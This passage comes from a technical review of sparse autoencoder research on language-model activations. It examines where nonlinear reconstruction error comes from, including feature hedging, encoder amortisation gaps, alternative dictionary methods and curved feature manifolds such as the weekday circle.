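The effect of width is better evidence against overlap. If missing features caused all of the nonlinear error, it should fall by about a fifth over this range of widths and eventually reach zero. The error hardly changed at layer 20, although the less certain results for other layers show some decline.

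Engels and colleagues suggest that the method failed because sums of random vectors are poor imitations of real activations. This is plausible, as other researchers have found that artificial activations need realistic sparsity and angles between latents to behave like real ones. If so, how well the method works depends on whether Gemma's undiscovered features are arranged more like SAE latents or more like random vectors, and the method's own evidence can't show which.

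### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If the SAE introduces the nonlinear error, a better SAE should have less of it. Engels and colleagues first kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm Lewis Smith had proposed for this purpose in the Google DeepMind research note *Replacing SAE Encoders with Inference-Time Optimisation* (2024).

Pursuit algorithms build the reconstruction one latent at a time instead of computing every strength in one pass. At each step they add the latent whose direction best matches what remains of the activation, stopping when they reach the allowed number of latents. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2.6, 0.8), which is the first direction at strength 2 plus the second at strength 1. The simplest version picks the first direction at strength 2.6, then the second at 0.64, and leaves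 a squared error of 0.23. Readjusting the strengths of both chosen latents gives 2 and 1, with no error. Gradient pursuit approximates this readjustment by taking one optimised step at a time, which makes it practical on the chips that run language models.

Engels and colleagues applied gradient pursuit to the layer 20 SAEs with about 60 active latents, using the same number of latents per token as the original encoder. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but nearly all of the improvement came from the linear part of the error, and the nonlinear part stayed almost constant.

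The encoder is therefore unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error by choosing latents poorly. If the SAE introduces the error, it must come mainly from the dictionary's directions or the limit on active latents, neither of which gradient pursuit changes. The limit probably contributes, since nonlinear error falls when SAEs use more latents per token.

Smith's note gives a reason to be cautious about weak features. The encoder and gradient pursuit assigned highly correlated strengths to one interpretable latent when its feature was strongly present, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith could not tell whether these weak activations were mostly noise or real features that the two methods detected differently. If they are noise, moving them between latents would matter little.

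Engels and colleagues next used linear regression to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of layer 19's activation and of what layer 20's attention and MLP blocks add to it. These reconstructions predicted 4–14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the total error. This could modestly reduce the unexplained terms when researchers trace computations through several layers, but it leaves most of the nonlinear error unexplained.

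The layer 20 reconstruction predicted about 50% of the nonlinear error. That figure is partly circular, because the reconstruction by definition contains the nonlinear error with its sign reversed. At the sizes estimated above, this overlap alone guarantees that the reconstruction predicts about a fifth of the nonlinear error's variance. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be surprising.

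### Independent evidence that SAEs introduce error

Experiments with known features give more direct evidence for introduced error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how ordinary training can give a latent the wrong direction. When an SAE has too few latents for two correlated features, it gets a lower loss by mixing some of the missing feature into the learned one than by representing the learned one correctly.

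In one of their examples, two perpendicular features have strength 1, and the SAE has a single latent. One feature appears alone on 30% of tokens, both appear on 10%, and the other never appears alone. If the latent points along the more common feature, the mean squared error is 0.10. If its direction contains about 30% as much of the rarer feature as of the common one, the error falls to 0.07. Minimizing the training objective therefore produces the wrong direction, and a better encoder or longer training won't correct it.

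Chanin and colleagues looked for this effect, which they call hedging, in real SAEs. They added 64 latents to an existing SAE, continued training, and measured whether the old latents moved along the new ones' directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much stronger in narrow SAEs, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but persisted at 65,536, the largest width they tried.

Hedging also complicates the division into linear and nonlinear error. In the example above, the latent's strength is always proportional to how far the activation extends along the latent's direction, so the error is an exactly linear function of the activation. Engels and colleagues would count it as linear error, although the SAE introduced it. Overlap between features makes the nonlinear part larger than the introduced error, but hedging can make it smaller, so the nonlinear part is not a reliable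 upper limit on introduced error.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs on artificial activations made entirely of linear features. The data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with realistic correlations and hierarchies such as "dog" within "animal". The SAEs have 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Each latent is scored by its F1 for detecting the closest true feature. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

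No SAE design scored above about 0.88. Supervised linear probes, each trained to detect one of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.97. The features were therefore easy to read from the activations, but the SAEs still misjudged when they were present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the hypothesis that features are linear.

Their data also suggest that SAEs shouldn't be judged by error alone. SAEs trained with a pursuit algorithm as their encoder had the lowest error but were poor at recovering the true features, and they explained more variance the more the features overlapped. The overlap apparently let them fit activations with the wrong latents. Gradient pursuit on a fixed dictionary is probably less prone to this, because the dictionary was learned with an ordinary encoder, but some of its 3–5% improvement could have the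 same cause.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* adds theoretical support. It derives an exact solution for SAEs in a simplified setting and finds that they generally fail to fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. None of this work measures what share of the error the SAE itself introduces when reconstructing a real language model's activations.

### The SAE or the network

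There is fairly strong evidence that introduced error is one component, because it appears in artificial data where every feature is linear, and because SAEs trained on Gemma 2 show signs of hedging. The claim that it makes up most of the nonlinear error depends on that error staying constant at layer 20 and on a calibration that worked for one kind of artificial data and failed for another. The 5-point gaps between the SAEs trained on the two parts add little evidence. Engels and colleagues argue only that introduced error exists as a separate term, and say its exact size is uncertain. In the abstract of the 2025 thesis, Engels emphasises subspaces that SAEs neglect and does not mention introduced error.

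*Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that SAEs trained only on medical text had less error overall, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. This fits their account, since the nonlinear share should rise if narrower training data help an SAE find more of the missing features without correcting its other mistakes. It would also rise if the remaining error came from curved features, because learning more directions need not reduce that error either.

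The nonlinear error could be compatible with a complete feature ontology even if the autoencoder did not introduce it. If the error comes from undiscovered features that overlap with learned ones, the list of features is unfinished but could in principle be completed. The error is evidence against a complete ontology only to the extent that it comes from structure that no sparse sum of directions can describe, and these experiments don't isolate that part.

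## Dictionaries changed to recover more of the error

If a better dictionary turns part of the error into interpretable latents, that part was never evidence against a complete list of features. Researchers have tried changing the training data, the encoder, and the assumption that a reconstruction is a sparse sum computed separately for each token.

Almost any model reconstructs better with more parameters or more active latents, so a lower error isn't enough by itself. Better inference can remove most of the error in artificial data, but the gains so far in real language models are smaller or harder to interpret.

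### Training on one subject

An SAE for general text has to share its latents among all the subjects in that text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs only on medical text, using about 195,000 exam and research questions with answers (roughly 50 million tokens). The SAEs had 16,000 to one million latents and reconstructed activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

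The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Google's Gemma Scope SAEs at every sparsity level, and inserting their reconstructions raised the model's loss less. A linear map also predicted less of their error. The researchers conclude that the medical SAEs found medical features that Gemma Scope had missed.

Anthropic's cut-off rule for rare concepts makes this plausible. By that rule, a dictionary would need about 10 million latents to represent a disease that appears once per 10 million tokens of general text. If the same disease appears once per 50,000 tokens of medical text, a dictionary trained on that text would need only 65,000.

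Some of the new latents fit this explanation. The medical SAEs had latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear and the catalase test for bacteria, while the Gemma Scope latents chosen for comparison included one for the word "often" and one for "a" and "an". The examples were hand-picked, though, and one of the ten medical latents shown seems to respond to the letters "lapse" in "prolapse".

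But narrower data would reduce the error even if activations contained no features. Suppose activations are compressed by keeping only the 500 directions of greatest variance. Medical text varies in fewer ways than general text, so 500 directions chosen for medical text would capture more of its variance than 500 chosen for general text. The training records also share a fixed layout of question, options and answer, which makes them even more repetitive.

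The paper does not test whether adding the medical latents to a Gemma Scope SAE removes the SAE's linear error on new medical text, which would be one way to separate these explanations. It also lacks another useful control, an SAE trained on 50 million tokens of general text.

The nonlinear error is also a problem for the claim that the medical SAEs are close to complete. The researchers describe the remaining error as smaller and more purely nonlinear, and conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. But the nonlinear error grew as a share of the activations' variance (FVU_nonlinear), not just as a share of the remaining error, even though the total error shrank. Finding missing features should leave the nonlinear error unchanged, or reduce it if the features overlap. The medical SAEs may have learned some missing features but also introduced new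 mistakes, perhaps because they trained on only 49 million tokens.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

For a given dictionary, each activation has a best sparse code, meaning the latents and strengths that reconstruct it most accurately within the sparsity limit. An SAE's encoder uses amortised inference, estimating this code in a single pass rather than searching for it. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to find the best code every time.

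O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder must leave a gap when a network has more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together. Three features in a plane are enough to show why. If their directions y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 120 degrees apart and at most two features are present at once, every activation is a weighted sum of these directions in exactly one way, so a search can recover the strengths perfectly.

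A standard encoder must compute the first feature's strength as e·x, where e is a fixed vector. For the result to be correct however strongly the second and third features are present, e must be perpendicular to both y₂ and y₃. But in a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two directions that are not parallel. With e equal to zero, the output is the same for every x, even if a constant is added to e·x.

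In practice the encoder has to trade off accuracy on single features against accuracy on combinations. If it measures each feature along that feature's own direction, it outputs the correct strength when the feature is alone. But when two features are both present at strength 1, it outputs 0.5 for each, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should be.

The theorem assumes that activations are sparse sums of features. Therefore, even if a network had a complete feature ontology and an SAE's dictionary contained every direction in it, the SAE would still reconstruct some activations wrongly.

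The proof does not show how large the gap is. It requires the encoder to be exactly right for every possible combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a one-pass encoder can still succeed on most activations if the combinations are random and the encoder starts close to the right dictionary. The restriction does not apply to encoders with several layers or repeated steps.

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Even with the true dictionary supplied, a standard encoder's strengths correlated nearly 10% less with the true strengths than a multilayer encoder's did. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

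They also trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 small:

| Method | Normalised squared error | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 36 |
| Multilayer encoder | 0.055 | 31 |
| Separate search for each activation | 0.070 | 19 |

The multilayer encoder removed 10% of the error while using fewer active latents. The search had a higher error but used about half as many latents as the SAE, so the comparison doesn't show which was better.

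The SAE has about 26 million weights, and the version with a multilayer encoder has about 162 million, more than GPT-2 small has.

Its latents were easier to explain, with a median F1 of 0.83 compared with about 0.6 for the SAE. This suggests the extra accuracy did not come from uninterpretable latents, although the test used only each latent's strongest activations. A powerful encoder might also compute properties that the language model never uses, which is one reason researchers have preferred simple encoders.

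### Sparse coding without an encoder

A more radical option is to remove the encoder from training. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called ConSDL. For each activation, an optimisation procedure selects latents and estimates their strengths under a sparsity penalty. A second step readjusts the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, which corrects shrinkage. The method then updates the dictionary.

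Before testing ConSDL, Choi and colleagues measured how much error comes from the encoder alone. They built artificial activations with 768 dimensions, each a sum of about 60 random directions, and trained TopK SAEs with exactly as many latents as there were true features. They then kept each dictionary and searched for better strengths:

| True features | Average cosine between learned and true directions | Unexplained variance with the encoder | Unexplained variance after the search | Share of error removed |
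|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 19% | 8% | 57% |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 35% | 30% | 15% |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 60% | 57% | 4% |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 60% | 58% | 4% |

The encoder caused more than half of the error when the dictionary was nearly correct, but with a bad dictionary, better strengths hardly reduced the error. The bottom two rows also show that a large error can occur even when the ontology is complete. The SAE has a latent available for every feature in these activations, yet it leaves about 60% of the variance unexplained.

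Gradient pursuit reduced the total error of Gemma Scope SAEs by only 3–5%, similar to the gain in the bottom two rows. Many of the Gemma Scope directions may be wrong, or Gemma's activations may have no correct sparse dictionary. The second would count against a complete ontology. The result is consistent with either explanation, and the comparison is rough because the SAE designs and search methods differ.

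ConSDL recovered nearly all of the true directions and strengths in all 16 artificial settings, including those with 12,288 features and very uneven frequencies. In these settings, the SAEs' large errors came entirely from how they were trained.

The results on real activations were less dramatic. Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and two vision models. Separate training runs of ConSDL produced more similar directions than runs of ordinary SAEs did, with an average cosine of 0.84 between matched directions. But they report that ConSDL reconstructed activations only about as accurately as the SAEs did.

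If poor inference caused most of the error in these models, ConSDL should have reduced it. That it did not is only weak evidence against the amortisation gap being the main cause, because ConSDL also penalises similar latents that are active together, which may reduce its accuracy. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than their artificial data, have more uneven frequencies, or depart from sparse sums of directions.

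Removing the encoder can make reconstruction worse. On Pythia-160M, a version without the readjustment step explained only 69% of the variance, and about 9,800 of its 12,288 latents never fired. Adding the step raised the explained variance to 92% and revived all the dead latents. ConSDL has no encoder matrix, so it has about half the parameters of an SAE of the same width, but it needs much more computation for each activation.

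### Coding the residual in steps

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, trained a dictionary called MP-SAE. It keeps an encoder but has it use matching pursuit, the simplest way to pick latents one at a time. They designed it for hierarchies, in which a specific concept such as "dog" occurs only with a general one such as "animal". Earlier work had found that language models tend to represent such pairs in perpendicular directions.

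An invented two-dimensional example shows what the steps add. Let "animal" have the direction (1, 0), "dog" (0, 1) and "vehicle" (0.6, 0.8), and consider three tokens:

| Token | Features present | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | "animal" at strength 6, "dog" at strength 1 | (6, 1) |
| Another animal | "animal" at strength 7 | (7, 0) |
| Truck | "vehicle" at strength 5 | (3, 4) |

The dog token lies on the straight line between the other two, because (6, 1) is ¾ of (7, 0) plus ¼ of (3, 4). Any linear readout therefore gives it a value between theirs, so any threshold that detects "dog" on this token also gives a false alarm on at least one of the others.

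Matching pursuit avoids this problem. The dot products of (6, 1) with the three directions are 6 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 4.4 for "vehicle". The algorithm picks "animal" at strength 6 and subtracts it, leaving (0, 1). The dot products are now 0, 1 and 0.8, so it picks "dog" at strength 1 and nothing is left. On the other two tokens, it picks "animal" or "vehicle" and stops after one step. A TopK encoder that used the same directions and kept the two largest dot products would choose "animal" and "vehicle" for the dog token.

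(Costa and colleagues define a hierarchy more strictly, with every direction at one level perpendicular to every direction at the others. "Dog" could not then overlap with "vehicle".)

In this example "dog" is an ordinary direction and the activation is an ordinary sum. Only the readout is nonlinear, because the amount subtracted depends on which latent came first. Costa and colleagues propose that features like this form part of the dark matter. If they are right, that part of the error is compatible with a complete ontology, and a standard encoder is poorly suited to finding it.

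In a test on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts (11 parents, three of which had three children each), standard SAEs tended to merge children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed for hierarchies, kept parents and children separate but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless siblings overlapped strongly.

With the same number of active latents, MP-SAE explained more variance than the other designs on four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2. It adds no parameters, because it uses the dictionary itself to choose latents, but it must compare the remainder with the whole dictionary at every step. Costa and colleagues call the better reconstruction "indirect evidence" that MP-SAE captures some of the hidden features.

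The evidence is indirect. They describe Engels and colleagues as having identified a class of features that linear encoders can't recover, but that work measured an error, which could also come from mistakes in representing features the SAE has already learned. Gradient pursuit left the nonlinear error on Gemma almost unchanged. That doesn't rule out the proposal, because the dictionaries in that test were trained with an ordinary encoder and might never have learned features that such an encoder can't recover.

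A bigger concern is that pursuit can reduce error by using the wrong latents, as it apparently did on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*. Choi and colleagues found something similar in language models. They measured how well the single best latent could separate the classes in 113 tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. MP-SAE scored 0.67 on both Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, while the best designs scored 0.73 and 0.75 respectively. On the two vision models, MP-SAE was among the best. The proposal therefore has more support for vision models than for language models.

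### Interactions between features

In an SAE's reconstruction, one latent's contribution never depends on another's. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that networks also encode how features combine. "Surprise" has a different meaning with "birthday" than with "diagnosis", for instance. Claflin's model therefore adds terms for pairs of latents. If two latents have strengths h₁ and h₂, and v₁ and v₂ are numbers learned for them, the added term is

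½[(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)² − (v₁h₁)² − (v₂h₂)²] = v₁v₂h₁h₂

This is zero unless both latents are active. The model has 300 such numbers for each latent and a second linear path from the latents to the reconstruction.

Claflin trained all the parts together on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 latents and 1,024 of them active at a time. The error was 0.162, 41% lower than the 0.275 of an ordinary SAE, and the KL divergence error was 52% lower. The added parts make up about a third of the model's 496 million parameters.

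But the pair terms contributed very little of this. The linear path alone reduced the KL error by 50.9%, the pair terms alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so adding the pair terms to the linear path gained only one percentage point. The pair terms account for only 3% of the parameters, but the result gives little reason to think that interactions explain much of the error.

The large gain from the linear path is puzzling. If the path reads the same latent strengths h as the ordinary decoder, it should add nothing, because Dh + Wh equals (D + W)h and a single decoder could learn the matrix D + W. The improvement may come from differences in training or from extra latents that only the second path can use. The baseline may also be weak, since Claflin reports another TopK SAE with 50,000 latents whose error of 0.136 is lower than the joint model's.

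A fairer control would be an ordinary SAE with the same number of parameters, which would give it about 25,000 more latents. In an earlier version that added the new parts to an already trained SAE, the linear path supplied 95.5% of the correction. Claflin acknowledges that a much larger SAE might learn some of what this path captured.

Claflin also looked for interactions in the model's behaviour. Changing one latent derived from the pair terms shifted the probabilities of formal and emotional words in a way that formality and emotion did not explain separately (p = 0.027). This is modest evidence that the latent affects how the two properties combine, but it doesn't show how common such effects are.

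Even strong interactions would not rule out a complete list, because a dictionary could include a separate latent for each important combination. But the list could become very long, since 50,000 latents form about 1.25 billion pairs.

### Context and dense latents

SAEs also treat every token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this suits language models poorly. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, activations spread over more dimensions as a text goes on, so later tokens probably need more active latents. A TopK SAE uses the same number for every token, which could help explain why SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

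Much of an activation is also predictable from its context. A combination of the previous 500 activations can reproduce up to 80% of the variance at the current token. (Some of this is automatic, because even 500 random directions would cover about 22% of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B.)

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the reconstruction into two parts. An attention layer predicts what it can from earlier tokens, with no limit on active latents, and a sparse code then describes what is new. The researchers compared it with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

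| Text | Error of the best SAE | Error of Temporal Feature Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.152 | 0.139 |
| Web text | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Code | 0.149 | 0.152 |

Even with the added attention layer, the method reduced the error by only 9% on stories and did not reduce it on the other two kinds of text. If the error were mostly accumulated context that did not fit within the sparsity limit, a contextual component without that limit should have removed much more of it. However, the two parts compete during training and the sparse part sometimes takes over, so the contextual part may not have captured everything it could.

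Temporal Feature Analysis mainly reorganises what SAEs already explain. Its predictable part groups the tokens of a story by event, while ordinary SAE latents mostly group them by word. Lubana and colleagues found that a smaller attention layer gave similar reconstructions, so the method need not add many parameters.

Some information may be useful on nearly every token, which conflicts more directly with sparsity. Sun and colleagues found that the dense latents in ordinary SAEs tend to come in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair lets an SAE record a quantity that can be positive or negative, even though the strength of each latent cannot be negative. Some dense latents track position in the text, while others track parts of speech, bind information to its context or regulate the uncertainty of the model's next prediction. They shift from carrying structural information in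 early layers to carrying signals about the output in the last ones.

A dense pair adds few parameters, about 9,000 weights in a model with 2,304 dimensions. It can remove at most the share of variance along its one direction. Its main drawback is reduced sparsity, because one latent of the pair is active on almost every token.

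## Curved and multi-dimensional features as a source of error

The dictionaries described so far mostly list single directions. Some properties of text may need several dimensions, and if a property's values form a curve or a surface, a sparse dictionary has to approximate that shape with separate latents. Researchers call such a property a feature manifold.

Feature manifolds can make reconstruction error fall more slowly as an SAE gets larger, and in artificial data they leave error that seems to level off above zero. Nobody has yet measured how much of a real SAE's error comes from them. Most feature manifolds would also be compatible with a complete list of features, as long as the list can include multi-dimensional ones.

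### The circle of weekdays

The best-known example is the days of the week. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the seven days lay around a circle in calendar order in the activations rebuilt from one group, and the months did in those rebuilt from another.

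A multi-dimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they count as two features. The breed of a dog also splits, because each breed can have its own direction and a dog usually has only one breed. A circle doesn't split in either way, because its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, constrain each other and are both nonzero at most angles.

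Read strictly, this definition excludes a set of seven isolated points, because any two of them lie on a straight line and so form a part with fewer dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore score how closely each feature meets the definition. The circles for days, months and years ranked in the top 30 among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents.

The models also use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

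The weekday circle contradicts the claim that every feature is one-dimensional, but not the claim that features add and scale. Chris Olah considers the second claim much more important. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, he explains that for a manifold to scale, each point on it must become a ray, so that moving outwards makes the feature stronger and moving around changes its meaning. The weekday data roughly fit this, since the radius of the circle grows with the feature's intensity, making the shape closer to a cone. Each ray behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, but a continuous circle would contain infinitely many such rays, with no reason to prefer one set over another.

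Olah also suggests testing whether a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, which would be some evidence for a real continuum. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very late" shifted a day towards the next one and "very early" towards the previous one.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (October 2026) tested the weekday circle more thoroughly in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found little structure between the days. In layer 2, they moved activations around the circle at a constant speed. The output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, as if the model were switching between seven states.

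They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6 degrees around the circle, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
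- **Uncertainty.** With "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's ray and moved towards the centre. It did not move around towards the other day.
- **Ordinary text.** Activations for the same weekday were widely scattered across web text, but most of the scatter came from the context shifting all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shift, seven separate clusters remained.

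If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven one-dimensional latents could describe the weekdays, so this standard example of a manifold need not leave unavoidable error. But weekdays are a discrete concept, and the researchers did not test continuous ones such as colour. They also acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses.

### What a circle costs a sparse dictionary

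A simple calculation shows when a continuous circle produces error. Suppose a feature takes every angle equally often, and an SAE has n latents spaced evenly around the circle. If only one latent can be active, the best strength for a point at an angle θ from its nearest latent is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin²θ. Averaged over the circle, the error is

½ − (n/4π) sin(2π/n)

| Latents around the circle | Error with one active latent | Error with two active latents |
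|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 0 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 16 | 1.3% | 0 |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0 |

Two neighbouring latents can together reconstruct any point between them exactly, so curvature causes error here only because the SAE limits how many latents can be active. A feature that spans several dimensions can need as many active latents as it has dimensions. If a token has 60 features that span 2.5 dimensions on average, an exact reconstruction could take 150 active latents. An SAE limited to 60 active latents would then leave some error even if its dictionary covered every feature.

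With one active latent, doubling the number of latents cuts the circle's squared error to about a quarter. The reduction is smaller for shapes with more dimensions. On a manifold with D intrinsic dimensions (the number of coordinates needed to locate a point), the distance between neighbouring latents shrinks as n^(−1/D), where n is the number of latents, so the squared error falls as n^(−2/D). When D is 8, doubling the latents removes only 16% of the error.

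### When manifolds take up the latents

An SAE has to divide its latents between covering known manifolds more finely and learning new features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this tradeoff by adapting earlier work on how neural networks allocate capacity. In their calculation, the most common features get one latent each if they are simple on-or-off features, but a common feature that is a manifold can keep taking up more latents.

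Let pᵢ be the frequency of the i-th most common feature, and nᵢ the number of latents assigned to it. The model assumes that frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)) and that the loss on each feature falls as nᵢ^(−β). With N latents in total, the SAE minimises

Σ pᵢ nᵢ^(−β), where Σ nᵢ = N

At the best allocation, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes. The gain from adding a latent to feature i is proportional to pᵢ nᵢ^(−(1+β)), so this quantity must be the same for every feature that has latents. Solving for nᵢ gives

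nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

The SAE has learned every feature up to the point where nᵢ drops to about 1. The effect of increasing N depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the rare features together keep a fixed share of the latents. The number of features found then grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, γ is above 1 and the most common features take a fixed share each. Setting nᵢ to 1 then shows that the number of features found grows only as

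N^(1/γ) = N^((1+β)/(1+α))

Take α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, which gives an exponent of 0.7. Adding up the allocations gives these approximate results:

| Latents | Features found | Latents per feature found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7,500 | 130 |
| 100 million | 190,000 | 530 |

With a hundred times as many latents, the SAE learns only 25 times as many features, and about a third of the dictionary represents the most common feature. If β were 1, the SAE would learn about one feature for every four latents at any large width.

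When β is less than α, the total loss falls only as N^(−β). If β is 0.05, doubling the dictionary size reduces the loss by about 3%. Gao and colleagues measured nearly the same rate for pure Gaussian noise, so a structured manifold and structureless noise could both look like an error floor.

A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in which only the most common feature was a manifold and the rest were on or off. With α at 0.5 and a much smaller β, 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and about 97 million latents went to the manifold. A β of about 0.05 would produce this split, and at that value the 97 million latents would reduce the loss on the manifold by only 60% compared with a single latent.

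### Why real SAEs may avoid this

The simulation assumes that an SAE can keep lowering its loss by adding latents to the same manifold. Michaud and colleagues checked this by training small SAEs on artificial shapes. On spheres where every point has the same radius, the loss kept falling as they added latents. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05.

But when the radius varied between 0.5 and 2, both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. That is enough for one latent in each direction along every axis, so the SAEs had probably learned a set of axes instead of covering the surface with local patches.

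A likely reason is the encoder's fixed threshold. If a latent fires when the activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction, a point at radius 1 activates it only within 26 degrees of that direction, but a point at radius 2 activates it within 63 degrees. The threshold therefore can't select the same small range of directions at every intensity.

Real features usually vary in intensity, as the weekday circle does, so this is the best evidence that manifolds do not absorb most latents in practice. Finely covered manifolds should also produce near-duplicate directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. In one SAE, every latent with a cosine above 0.97 to its nearest neighbour had a dead neighbour. However, this check can miss manifolds with many dimensions, because even ten thousand random directions in an eight-dimensional space are typically about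 20 degrees from their nearest neighbours, a cosine of only 0.94.

The frequencies also support this conclusion, though less reliably. After correcting an apparent error by Michaud and colleagues, the slopes they measured for Gemma's latents imply a negative α. In that case, β could be smaller than α only if adding latents increased the loss. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs waste many latents on manifolds.

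### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, examined how SAEs actually represent these shapes. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds, so features still add, but each can be curved. An SAE can represent such a manifold in several ways:

| Pattern | Latents used for the manifold | Latents active at one point |
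|---|---|---|
| Capture | About as many as its dimensions | The same small group everywhere |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, different in each region |
| Dilution | Many more | A larger group that overlaps with those of nearby regions |

Shattering and dilution are forms of tiling, in which each latent covers only part of the manifold. All three patterns can give low reconstruction error.

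The paper proves that a group of k latents captures a manifold under certain conditions. The manifold must lie in a k-dimensional flat space, and the k latents must span exactly that space. Every pair of latents in the dictionary must also have an absolute cosine below 1/(2k − 1). If these conditions hold and the SAE's error on the manifold is at most λ, an idealised decoder using only those k latents has an error at most proportional to λ.

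These conditions are strict. For a circle, k is 2 and all cosines must be below 1/3, but eight latents spaced evenly around a circle have neighbouring cosines of 0.71. The proof also uses a form of matching pursuit that allows negative strengths. An ordinary SAE has only positive strengths, so it needs at least three latents to cover a circle centred on zero. No three directions in a plane can all have absolute cosines below one half, so such an SAE can't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem shows that capture is possible with a suitable dictionary and decoder, but it gives little reason to expect capture from standard training.

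Bhalla and colleagues next built artificial 128-dimensional activations from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, with four present at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and between 3 and 25 active at a time. Too few active latents shattered the manifolds and too many diluted them. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents, which is surprisingly low because the four manifolds together span 10 or 11 dimensions on average. That few latents can't represent every dimension on most inputs, so even the best capture was probably incomplete.

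Researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts such as temperature, colour, age and year, using SAEs of five designs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept's manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the manifold's number of dimensions, which they interpret as dilution. For the year concept, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the final digit, firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

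Manifolds could plausibly cause error through dilution. If an SAE uses more active latents for a concept than the concept has dimensions, it has fewer left for everything else in the activation. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how much of the SAEs' error lay on the manifolds or resulted from this shortage of latents.

They attribute much of the problem to researchers interpreting latents one at a time. A single latent may cover only a small part of a colour manifold, so its description can be misleading even if the group of latents preserves the geometry. Different SAEs had quite different latents but represented the same manifolds in similar ways, which could also help explain why repeated training runs produce different individual latents.

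To find such groups without knowing the concepts in advance, they fitted a model from physics, the Ising model, to which latents are active together:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other, after controlling for all other latents. Strong couplings of either sign can link the parts of one manifold. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

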